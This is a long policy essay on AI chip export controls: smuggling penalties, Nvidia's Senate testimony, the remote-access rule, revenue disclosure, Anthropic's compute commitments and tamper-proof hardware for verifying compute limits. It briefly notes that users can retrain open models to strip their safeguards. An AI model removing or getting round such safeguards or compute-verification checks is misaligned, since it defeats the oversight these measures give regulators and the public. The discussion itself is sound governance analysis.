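The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 caps the civil penalty for each violation at $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a sale of this size, the cap is twice the sale's value. A sale that breaks several rules could bring a larger total penalty, but a company that settles usually pays less than the maximum.

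The calculation leaves out criminal penalties. For wilful violations, the Act allows fines of up to $1 million per violation and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. The executive who approves the sale would receive only a tiny part of the $700 million, so the risk of prison may matter more to her than the fine does to the company.

The government can also take away a company's right to export. Nvidia's gross profit averaged about $22 billion a month in the six months to July 2026. If getting caught cost it a month's gross profit, a 10% chance of getting caught would add $2.2 billion to the expected loss, and the sale would clearly not be worth the risk. Nvidia's annual report lists criminal sanctions, limits on its business and damage to its reputation as possible results of a violation. But a government that wants American companies to lead in AI would hesitate to shut Nvidia down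 for a month, so Nvidia may not take that threat very seriously.

The calculation also overstates what Nvidia gains from a suspicious sale when chips are scarce. If another buyer would take the chips for 5% less, refusing the suspicious buyer costs $50 million, not $700 million, and the expected penalty is four times that amount. A shortage therefore gives Nvidia little reason to sell to smugglers. But it gives resellers more reason to smuggle, because Chinese buyers will pay them more for chips they can't get legally. A shell company also can't pay a $2 billion fine and has no future business to lose.

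This makes large sellers the easiest to deter, but a large seller can reduce its own risk by not investigating its buyers. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of the penalty if it has investigated the buyer and found evidence of smuggling, and a 2% chance if it never investigated, because prosecutors would struggle to prove that it knew. Not investigating cuts the expected penalty from $200 million to $40 million. The rule on red flags is meant to remove this advantage, but it works only if someone can show that the seller saw the warning signs. In the test for safety features, the penalty is part of *a*, the company's own avoidable loss. The harm that smuggled chips do to outsiders affects the company's decision only through that penalty or through its employees' consciences.

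### From "no evidence" to an admission

In May 2025 Huang said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting AI chips, and he repeated this in November 2025. In April 2026 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had "dropped to zero".

At a Senate hearing, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told committee chairman Tim Scott, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first acknowledgement of the smuggling, but *Warren Tells Huang 'You Lied to the Public'* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he had admitted it to a House committee two days earlier.

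Warren accused Huang of lying to the public and to investors, since newspapers were already reporting the smuggling when he denied it. Huang said it was not a lie, because Nvidia's investigations at the time had not convinced the company that Megaspeed was diverting chips. Nvidia could still have had some evidence of diversion without finding it convincing. Huang told Senator Mike Rounds that he had learned "around the 2025 timeframe" that Megaspeed might be diverting chips, but he called that date a guess.

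The denial in November 2025 is harder to defend than the one in May, because Nvidia had stopped supplying Megaspeed by then. A company might drop a customer over a suspicion it couldn't prove in court, but a chief executive who knew of such a suspicion could have said that Nvidia was looking into it.

In his more carefully worded written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) says he believes that Nvidia never supplied restricted chips to a buyer that "it believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". That could be true whether Nvidia checked every customer thoroughly or checked none.

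He also had a conflict of interest. Huang confirmed a relationship with Alice Huang, who led Megaspeed until 2025, and said it lasted from the second half of 2024 until late 2025 or early 2026. Nvidia was selling chips to Megaspeed for part of that time, and he told senators that he had not volunteered the relationship to Nvidia's board. Directors who didn't know about it could not have asked someone else to handle Megaspeed, whether or not the relationship changed any decision. Huang denies giving Alice Huang any confidential information. In another part of the Decoding Fox News transcript, Senator Ruben Gallego was concerned about influence as well as information, since Huang was lobbying Congress at the time.

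### Nvidia's board

Warren had questioned the board's oversight six months before the hearing, in a letter of 1 June 2026 to Nvidia's general counsel and the chair of the board's audit committee, which oversees financial and legal risks. She asked whether the committee considered chip diversion a material risk, whether it had reviewed Nvidia's checks on customers after the Super Micro charges, whether it had brought in outside auditors, and what records supported the claim that there was no evidence of diversion. She also noted that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner.

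Her last question was probably the most useful, because a board that asks management for the evidence behind a public denial learns either that the evidence is good or that nobody has checked.

On 17 November, five days after Huang resigned as chief executive, Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs the three-director committee, which will meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts. The company's national security and trade compliance teams report directly to the committee, and to the chief executive on daily operations. Nvidia has also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence. The board soon reinstated Huang, who says the chief security officer will now report to him.

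The direct line to the committee matters more than the new titles. An employee who doubts a billion-dollar customer can now go to directors who don't run the sales business. If the arrangement works, Nvidia will find it harder to avoid learning bad news, and its expected penalty for a bad sale will rise.

But the directors' main duty is to Nvidia and its shareholders. The committee may help them judge *a* more accurately, for example by showing how much Nvidia could lose if the government restricted its exports, but it gives them no new reason to count *x*, the effect on outsiders. A sale that is legal, profitable and bad for public safety could pass every review the committee conducts.

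### The rule on remote access

In November 2026 the US government extended its export rules to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the change in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately but can be revised after public comment. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details.

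Under the rule, anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide, including to chips already abroad if their owner later transfers them or starts using them this way.

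The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s. Data centres that work together as one system count as one.

A separate part of the rule created the licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. It exempts sales to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, if the seller reports the sale. Microsoft could therefore receive chips for a data centre in Malaysia without this licence, but a Malaysian cloud company could not.

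The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to punish and so take more care. It also gives them an advantage over local competitors, which may explain part of its appeal. But American ownership doesn't guarantee that a data centre's operator knows who its customers are.

The remote access rule will be difficult to enforce. It depends on what the seller knows, so, like the older rules, it gives sellers a reason not to ask. A Chinese company can rent through a front company whose papers show a parent in another country. It could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres, which would give it 7,000 without reaching the threshold at any of them. Training one large model that way would be hard because the chips would have to exchange data between sites, but the company could still serve customers or run many smaller experiments.

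Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". That threat is weak against a company that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also considers some of the government's claims open to challenge, particularly those about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal.

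The government's commitment is also in doubt. According to Faisal, CBS News reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and his deputies had impeded dozens of inquiries into Nvidia chip smuggling, and that frustrated investigators sent cases to the FBI instead. The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026) describes divisions within the administration over the affair. The Commerce Department, which includes BIS, will have to enforce the rule, although according to BIS's announcement the Treasury wrote it, at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council.

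### The H200 and the 25% fee

While prosecutors pursued smugglers, the government was approving sales to China. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the sales. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwells, which remained off limits.

The Commerce Department issued its rule in January 2026 and began reviewing licence applications case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. Fox Business' *Trump administration greenlights Nvidia AI chip exports to China* lists the conditions. An independent laboratory in the United States has to test the chips, Nvidia has to certify that American customers have enough, and China can receive no more than half as many as Nvidia sells in the United States. Buyers may not use the chips for military purposes. Newsday reports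 that under a similar arrangement in August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from some chip sales to China in return for licences.

Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s at about $27,000 each, when Nvidia had around 700,000 in stock. How many they received is disputed. Huang made his claim of a zero market share more than three months after the approval. Warren told the December hearing, without giving dates or models, that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China. If those chips were all H200s sold at the reported price, the fee would be almost $7 billion. If Huang was right, the fee had raised very little by April. Nvidia's revenue by country would help settle this only if it were based on where the chips' final users are.

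Economists often recommend taxing an activity by the amount of harm it does to outsiders, so that a company goes ahead only if its gain is larger than the harm. The H200 fee is instead 25% of the chip's price. At a 75% gross margin, a $27,000 chip earns Nvidia $20,250 before the fee and $13,500 after it. If the chip does $25,000 of expected harm to outsiders, the harm is larger than Nvidia's gain before the fee, but Nvidia still profits from the sale. If the chip does only $1,000 of harm, the $6,750 fee is nearly seven times the harm.

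The fee also gives the government more reason to approve sales, beyond the tax it already collects on profits. At the 21% US corporate tax rate, the government would get roughly $4,250 from the sale of each chip without the fee. With the fee, it gets about $9,600, more than twice as much, including tax on Nvidia's remaining profit.

A government could earn money from a sale and still represent the public well, because the money belongs to the public. But the fee arrives immediately, while the harm is uncertain and may come years later under a different president. When estimates of the harm differ by a factor of ten, officials who want the revenue can choose a low one without lying. The fee also doesn't compensate people in other countries, such as those in Taiwan, who would bear much of the danger if the chips strengthened China's army.

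Officials may also have personal financial interests. Warren said at the hearing that Trump apparently owns tens of millions of dollars of Nvidia stock and that Lutnick's family also seems to hold some. If she is right, they gain from Nvidia's sales whatever happens to the fee.

The November rule on remote access is weak evidence that the fee has not made the government lenient, because the government collects no 25% fee when a Chinese company rents a chip in Malaysia or buys a smuggled one. Closing those routes may even push buyers towards H200s, on which it does collect the fee. A better test would be whether the government refuses a large, legal H200 order on safety grounds.

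### The case for spreading American chips

Huang argues that the United States benefits most when the world builds its AI on American technology. He told senators that American companies should be free to compete abroad with older chips if the government allows it. Restrictions could push foreign buyers towards Huawei for years. Nvidia also uses its profits to develop better chips. Some White House officials have made a similar case. Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser, equated winning the AI race with market share.

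AI Frontiers replies that selling chips doesn't spread American AI, because buyers can run any model on them, including Chinese ones. Supporters of exports often compare AI chips with Huawei's mobile network equipment, but that equipment's hardware and software come as a package. In one count, 100 of 103 Chinese models were trained on American hardware. Selling chips to China may therefore help competitors of American AI developers, which were themselves short of chips.

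The article also argues that Huawei is unlikely to replace Nvidia quickly. It estimated that Huawei would make 805,000 AI chips in 2025, too few even for China, and would not have a chip to match the H200 before the end of 2027. These estimates are good evidence against the claim that Nvidia was about to lose the world market, but weaker evidence about the 2030s, because Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips have more reason to improve the software for Huawei's. Software is currently one of Nvidia's main advantages.

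AI Frontiers proposes renting out chips in American data centres instead of selling them abroad. The owner would still earn money from foreign customers, and could check them and cut off any dangerous ones. Nvidia might sell just as many chips, but to different buyers. However, a foreign government worried about depending on the United States would like rented chips even less than tracked ones.

### Does denying chips to China make AI safer?

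Most politicians in this debate focus on national security, which overlaps with AI safety but isn't the same. Keeping chips from the Chinese military may protect the United States and its allies without making anyone's AI less likely to escape control.

Supporters of denying China these chips argue that it could use them for weapons, cyberattacks and surveillance, and that outsiders have little influence over how Chinese developers test their models. Many of the best downloadable models come from China, and users can retrain such models to remove their safeguards. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would release these models later, which would give defenders more time.

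Huang, by contrast, says open models help researchers examine AI and make it safer. Both effects are real. Open models are probably a net benefit to safety while they are too weak to do serious damage, but less so as they improve, because nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Refusing to sell chips to China doesn't always make the public safer, because while Nvidia's suppliers are working at full capacity, a chip it doesn't sell there usually goes to another buyer. Suppose China would buy 100,000 chips and displacement is 0.8, meaning that 80,000 of them would go to other buyers if Nvidia refused the sale. Suppose also that those other buyers would do one unit of harm to the public per chip. If Chinese buyers would do 1.5 units of harm per chip, refusing the sale reduces total harm by 70,000 units. If they would do only 0.5, because they are behind the frontier and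 would use the chips mainly to serve customers, refusing increases total harm by 30,000 units.

People who worry mainly about misuse and military power tend to think Chinese buyers are worse than American ones. Those who worry mainly about loss of control have less reason to think so, because the most capable models come from American developers, who might use the additional chips to advance the frontier faster.

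A larger American lead would make time for safety research only if American developers used it to slow down when they found a problem. Some supporters of export controls argue that a larger lead would let developers do this. It could, but the politicians who want to deny China chips don't usually want the lead used that way. Scott, for example, said in his opening statement that neither losing the AI race nor sitting it out was an option (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

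Denying China Nvidia's chips could also make a future agreement harder to verify. If Chinese developers use these chips, inspectors could in principle build on features the chips already have, such as attestation. If China relies on its own chips, the United States and China would have to agree on new devices that both trust. But Chinese officials already suspect that Nvidia's chips contain backdoors, so they might insist on new devices anyway.

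The amount of smuggling matters less when legal sales are large. If smugglers took 100,000 chips to China in a year, legal sales of the 700,000 H200s that Nvidia had in stock would have supplied seven times as many. Catching every smuggler would then barely slow Chinese developers, unless they needed Blackwells. Export controls are more likely to delay them if they cover sales, smuggling and renting together, though better algorithms would still shorten the delay.

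## What companies must disclose about AI hardware

To judge how much export controls slow Chinese developers, outsiders need to know where Nvidia's chips end up. The company's accounts divide its revenue by country, but the country billed is not always where the products are shipped. In fiscal 2025, which ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed customers in Singapore $23.7 billion, or 18% of its revenue, but shipments there accounted for less than 2%.

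*The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) quotes Nvidia's explanation that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, and that the products were "almost always shipped elsewhere". Many global companies centralise invoices this way, and Singapore's government backed Nvidia's account. TrendForce's *Singapore States Less Than 1% of NVIDIA's Revenue Tied to Physical Shipments* (2025) reports that a minister put physical deliveries to Singapore at under 1% of Nvidia's revenue. The revenue billed to Singapore is therefore poor evidence of smuggling. But at least $21 billion of products went to other places, which the invoice addresses don't identify.

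### Invoices and headquarters

In autumn 2025, Nvidia began to count revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and recalculated earlier years the same way. The table, in billions of dollars, combines Voronoi's (2025) revenue figures by billing address with the figures by headquarters in Nvidia's *Segment Information*.

| Country | Fiscal 2025, by billing address | Fiscal 2025, by headquarters | Fiscal 2026, by headquarters |
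|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 61.3 | 77.5 | 149.6 |
| Singapore | 23.7 | Not listed | Not listed |
| Taiwan | 20.6 | 23.6 | 42.3 |
| China, including Hong Kong | 17.1 | 25.0 | 19.7 |
| Other | 7.9 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

Nvidia wrote that customers' headquarters give "a better representation of the geographic profile of our revenue". The new method raised the figure for China by $7.9 billion, or 46%, so Nvidia probably did not adopt it to hide Chinese sales, even though it removed Singapore from the table. The increase shows that Chinese companies had paid for billions of dollars of Nvidia products through offices in other countries. Some or all of those sales may have been legal, since Nvidia could still sell Chinese companies gaming cards and weaker AI chips.

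Nvidia's new method counts revenue by where the customer has its headquarters, which can differ from where the chips end up. Super Micro is based in California, so chips that Nvidia sells to it count as American revenue, including any that smugglers later took to China inside Super Micro's servers. Taiwanese companies also build servers for customers elsewhere. Nvidia estimates that 76% of its fiscal 2026 data centre revenue from Taiwanese companies came from end customers in the United States and Europe. The other 24% could be worth up to $10 billion, and Nvidia doesn't break it down by country in the note.

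These figures can't settle the dispute over how much Nvidia earns from China. The short seller Culper claims China provided more than 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, which would be about $32 billion. Nvidia reports $19.7 billion from companies headquartered there. Both could be right, because Culper includes chips that reached China through companies based elsewhere.

A table of first delivery addresses would help, but it would not show where buyers moved chips afterwards. The accounts also do not identify the largest buyers. One direct customer provided 22% of Nvidia's revenue in fiscal 2026, or about $47.5 billion. US accounting rules require a company to disclose that such a customer exists, but not its name.

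### What matters to an investor

Nvidia prepares these figures for investors, whom US securities law is designed to protect. The law's central concept is materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) applied the same standard to buying and selling shares. The court held that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on how probable it is and how large it would be relative to the company's whole business. Companies don't have to publish every material fact, but they must report many of them in official filings, and they may not mislead investors by leaving one out.

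Suppose a chip company makes a profit of $100 billion a year, and one of its sales has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that would cost the company $2 billion and outsiders $200 billion. The expected loss is $20 million for the company and $2 billion for outsiders. Investors would hardly notice a loss of 0.02% of annual profit, so the company has no duty to tell them about it. For a company with an annual profit of $500 million, the same $20 million would be 4% of profit, close to the 5% that accountants often use as a rough guide to what matters to investors. A larger company can therefore leave larger dangers out of its disclosures. Even if Nvidia had received all of the $510 million in the Super Micro case, that would have been only 0.4% of its fiscal 2025 revenue.

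Limited liability widens the gap because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company is worth $1 trillion, a disaster that does $10 trillion of damage to outsiders hurts its owners no more than one that does $1 trillion of damage, except through its effect on the owners' other assets.

The interests of investors and outsiders overlap when harm costs the company money. A fine, a lost export licence or a contract that the company can't leave may be material. When the US government began to require licences to export the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia had to tell investors, and it recorded a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it no longer needed. In the test for safety features, securities law requires companies to disclose part of *a*, their own avoidable loss, but they have to disclose *x*, the effect on outsiders, only where somebody can make them pay for it.

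A securities filing can include a danger to everybody if that danger also threatens the business. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the filing that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Nolan considers these perhaps the wildest risk disclosures ever from a company going public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks they are too mild, because the filing mentions extinction only briefly and plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. Such a warning protects the company from lawsuits by disappointed investors, and the law doesn't require the company to estimate how likely the catastrophe is.

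Lawmakers can choose a different standard, as the European Union did with "double materiality". Its sustainability reporting rules require large companies to report their important effects on people and the environment as well as the effects on their own finances. The standards have no chapter on AI safety, so a company would have to decide for itself that its chips belong in the report. A narrower exception in US rules requires companies to disclose environmental cases brought by a government if the penalty could reach $300,000, or a higher limit they choose of up to $1 million. Even $1 million is trivial for a company of Nvidia's size, and because the maximum doesn't rise with company size, a larger company can't leave out larger penalties.

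### Anthropic's computing contracts

*Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that up to 20% of the shares were for ordinary savers. Anyone deciding whether to buy them would want to know which bills Anthropic would still have to pay if demand fell. The same information helps outsiders judge whether the company could afford to delay a model for safety.

Before the filing, the public had to piece together the terms of Anthropic's contracts from what its suppliers published. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) took its figures from SpaceX's share sale in May. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* found some of the terms of Amazon's funding in Amazon's quarterly report. A developer that doesn't sell securities to the public can keep most of this information private.

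The table shows the main terms, taken from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) and *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

| Supplier | Commitment | Ends | If Anthropic needs less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | It pays the shortfall |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | It pays the shortfall |
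| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | It can cancel only capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |

Journalists who read the first version of Anthropic's S-1 reached very different totals for its compute commitments. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a range starting at $542 billion, while Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, put the total at up to $750 billion. Zinner explains that some of the amounts are minimum payments, some are under contracts that either side can cancel, and others depend on future deliveries. Anthropic had also left the totals in its table of commitments blank. It later filled them in, and the 10 November amendment put the total at $900.9 billion, according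 to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

Of that total, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months after September 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. Anthropic had $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, not counting money from the share sale. At that rate, it could have paid those bills for 22 months without any revenue, though it would also have had to pay its staff. The contracts alone would not force Anthropic to release a dangerous model within a few months. The payments later rise to an average of almost $10 billion a month between October 2027 and the end of 2030.

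The SpaceXAI contracts make a long delay a little cheaper. They will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity. If Anthropic gave notice at the start of a six-month delay, it would save the last three months' payments, or $9.3 billion. But it might not get the chips back, so a company that expects to need them again would probably keep paying.

Google has agreed to provide Anthropic with up to $20 billion of further financing, partly on condition that Anthropic's revenue over the previous 12 months reaches certain targets. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them. A delay that cut revenue could therefore postpone funding when Anthropic most needed it. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets in the past, so probably only a long delay would matter.

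The filing also shows how Anthropic uses its computing power. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that computing cost the company $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and that less than a third of that went to serving customers. Investors care about this split because research spending pays off later, if at all, but they have much less reason to ask how much of the research was about safety.

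Investors who learn something worrying may also be unable to act on it. Anthropic's founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026). A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the board, and the law requires the company to balance shareholders' interests with those of other people it affects. These arrangements may protect the public, but they don't depend on what shareholders learn from the filing.

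### Rules on reporting compute

Governments have also written rules that ask about computing power directly, and these don't depend on what investors want to know.

| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order of 2023, training | AI developers | Training plans, protection of model weights, results of safety tests | Commerce Department | 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
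| US executive order of 2023, clusters | Anyone who acquires or holds a large cluster | Its existence, location and total computing power | Commerce Department | 10^20 operations a second in one data centre |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Training compute, training time and energy use | EU and national authorities, on request | Stricter duties, and a duty to notify the EU, from 10^25 operations |
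| EU data centre reporting | Data centre operators | Energy and water use, installed power | A European database | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment |
| California's SB 53 | AI developers | Safety plans, serious incidents, risks from internal use | The public and the state's emergency office | 10^26 operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million |

The cluster rule in President Biden's order came closest to requiring reports on hardware investment, because it applied to anyone who had the chips, regardless of how they used them. Its threshold was high, equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, each of which can do about 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning the order's requirements into quarterly reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finalized its proposal.

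California's SB 53, passed in 2025, focuses on developers' conduct. It requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased model weights, and normally to report serious safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, imposes similar duties with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Neither law requires developers to disclose how many chips they have bought or who else uses them.

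Better algorithms have also weakened thresholds based on training compute. SB 53's duty to publish a report with each new frontier model applies only above 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 did not reach that threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them. A hardware threshold would not weaken in the same way, because a company with 50,000 chips can do a great deal with them whatever the size of its largest training run.

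The EU's AI Act requires developers to report on their models, and its data centre rule requires operators to report on their buildings. If a developer rents the building, neither report has to show which chips trained which model. The newest US requirement, in the November 2026 rule on remote access, covers another part of the supply chain by making sellers report certain exports to American-owned data centres. A regulator would need all this information to follow a chip from the seller to its user.

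### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Even accurate reports may change nothing. Two older disclosure rules, which had very different results, give some idea of what to expect.

A provision of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to stop armed groups in the Democratic Republic of the Congo from earning money by selling minerals. Under the rule that followed in 2012, a listed company has to find out where it gets any tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold that its products need. If the metal may have come from Congo or a neighbouring country, the company has to investigate its supply chain and publish what it finds, but it can still buy the metal.

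The US Securities and Exchange Commission expected its conflict minerals rule to affect about 6,000 companies and to cost them $3 billion to $4 billion at first, or more than $500,000 each. About 1,300 companies filed reports in 2014. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 67% of them could not determine which country their minerals came from. That year a court struck down part of the rule because forcing companies to say that their products had not been found "conflict free" violated their freedom of speech.

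The law seems to have done harm in Congo. Some buyers avoided the region altogether, which hurt honest miners as well as armed groups. In *More legislation, more violence?* (2018), Nik Stoop, Marijke Verpoorten and Peter van der Windt compared places with different numbers of gold mines before and after the law. They estimated that it increased battles by 44% and violence against civilians by 28% in a territory with an average number of gold mines. The Congolese government had also suspended mining in the region for six months, so it is hard to be sure how much of the increase came from the American law. But in 2024 the Government Accountability Office also found no evidence that the rule had reduced violence, and it linked the rule to more fighting around small mines for gold, which is easy to smuggle and hard to trace.

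Mandatory carbon reporting in the United Kingdom worked better. From 2013, British companies listed on major stock exchanges had to publish their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Benedikt Downar and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared these companies' plants with those of European companies the rule did not cover. They used emissions data that plants already had to report for the EU's carbon market, so the results did not depend on the new disclosures. Emissions at the British companies fell by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in gross margins.

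That 8% probably overstates the benefit to the climate. The EU's carbon market limited total emissions, so a plant that polluted less left more permits for others to buy. A study that looks only at the companies that report will miss this displacement.

Companies had more control over what they reported under the carbon rule than under the minerals rule. A British manufacturer could measure its own emissions, compare them with a competitor's and decide to burn less gas. An American electronics company was many steps away from a mine in Congo, and the easiest way to produce a clean report was to buy minerals from other countries. Reports on how a developer uses its own chips would resemble the carbon case. Reports on the end users of exported chips would be closer to the minerals case, and a cautious server maker might respond by refusing every customer in Malaysia.

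Advanced chips are easier to trace than gold because a few companies make nearly all of them, and many carry a private key that identifies them. A regulator could also ask the buyer and seller in each sale for reports and compare them, as tax authorities compare the wages that employers and workers report. If a chip maker reports delivering 100,000 chips to a cloud company that can account for only 92,000, the two companies would have to explain the other 8,000. This method works less well when the buyer is a shell company that never files a report, but the regulator can treat the missing report as a warning sign.

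Nobody knows whether safety would respond to disclosure as strongly as carbon did. Emissions have an agreed unit, and safety doesn't.

### A minimum report on a hardware investment

A useful rule would cover large purchases, leases and rental contracts, because a company can control chips without owning them. A threshold equal to the performance of 10,000 H100s, or about $300 million of chips at $30,000 each, would leave out most universities and small companies. To stop companies from splitting orders to stay under the threshold, the rule would add together all commitments made by a company and its affiliates within a year.

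The proposed report has six items, each with a public version and a more detailed one for regulators.

| Item | Public | Regulators only |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Total computing performance, delivery years and length of the commitment | Number and identity of the chips at each site |
| Location class | Country, and whether the company owns, leases or rents the site | Addresses and network layout |
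| End user | Shares by type of user and by the parent company's country, including a share for "unknown" | Names of large customers |
| Security features | Share of chips with confidential computing and location checks switched on | Sites without them, and flaws not yet fixed |
| Safety work | Share of computing time in the past year | Records of individual projects |
| Cost of delay | Minimum payments, exit rights, and money lost if a model is six months late | Prices and detailed contract terms |

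The length of the commitment would help outsiders estimate whether displacement was closer to 0.8, as with immediate orders during a shortage, or to 0.25, as with contracts that lead manufacturers to build more.

Reporting the "unknown" share is meant to weaken a seller's incentive not to investigate its buyers. If a company had to publish every year that it didn't know who used 24% of its chips, investors, journalists and regulators would ask why, though the company might still prefer not to know.

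Companies will be tempted to stretch the definition of safety work. In Larsen and Dean's illustrative split, the developer could report anything from less than 4% to 8% of its compute as safety work, depending on what it counted. The rule should define the categories, keep safeguards separate from research, and let an auditor inspect a sample of the projects. A high reported share would still not prove that the research is good.

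The cost of delay should include lost sales, contractual penalties and any financing that the delay would postpone. It should exclude bills that the company owes whether or not it releases the model. Because the company would have to estimate lost sales and could exaggerate them to argue against regulation, the report should list them separately from amounts set by contract.

Companies can reasonably ask to keep some of this information secret. A rival could use exact delivery dates to work out when a developer plans to train its next model, and a supplier's prices are valuable to its other customers. The case for secrecy is much weaker for totals. Anthropic has already published its minimum payments to three named suppliers, during a record-breaking share sale.

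Theft is a better reason to keep details from the public, because thieves could use a list of the sites where chips run without encryption to choose targets. Disclosing only that 80% of a company's chips run with encryption would help thieves much less, and customers could still use the figure to compare suppliers. Smugglers would also benefit from knowing which locations inspectors can't check.

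Attackers would also want the regulator's files. The regulator could store the addresses separately from the chips' identities, and collect details of unfixed flaws only when it had staff who could act on them. The US government would also have to decide which agency receives the reports. The Commerce Department knows the chips and the export rules, but it also issues the licences on which the government collects its 25% fee. A second agency should therefore be able to read the reports and compare them with the sales that Commerce approves.

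## Rules and payments that could make safer hardware worth building

A developer can misreport how it uses its chips, and an auditor who samples a few projects may miss a secret one. Hardware-enabled mechanisms, features of a chip or server that let others verify or limit its use, could make false reports much harder to sustain. Companies already sell some of the parts, such as attestation, but design them for customers who want protection from a cloud company. Nobody yet sells an AI chip that could convince a rival government that the chip's owner is keeping a promise.

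*Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, compares AI to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers were reluctant because they couldn't tell how far a car had travelled. A chip that could prove which tests a model had passed might similarly help the model's developer win cautious customers. The comparison works less well for a promise not to train a dangerous model in secret, because few customers would pay extra for proof of that. Governments might pay, but they have little use for the proof until they have a rule or treaty to enforce, and they are reluctant to sign a treaty they can't verify. A company that built the hardware first would therefore run the risk that no agreement follows.

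### A guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small second processor, called a guarantee processor, that can see the data and instructions going in and out of the chip. The guarantee processor's design would be public so that rival governments could check it for backdoors.

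If several governments agreed that nobody may train a model with more than 10^27 operations without notifying the other governments, they could check whether developers complied.

1. The guarantee processor on each chip keeps a record of the chip's calculations. It repeats a random sample of them to catch false entries.
2. The guarantee processors in a data centre exchange encrypted, signed messages and add up the operations that went into the model.
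3. They sign a statement that the total is below 10^27, which reveals neither the exact total nor the model's weights.
4. The other governments check that the signatures come from genuine devices.

If somebody opens an enclosure, its sensors make the device erase its signing key, so it can no longer produce valid statements. The device could also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that a guarantee processor would ideally have about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power, enough to repeat the work of one of the chip's 192 main computing units.

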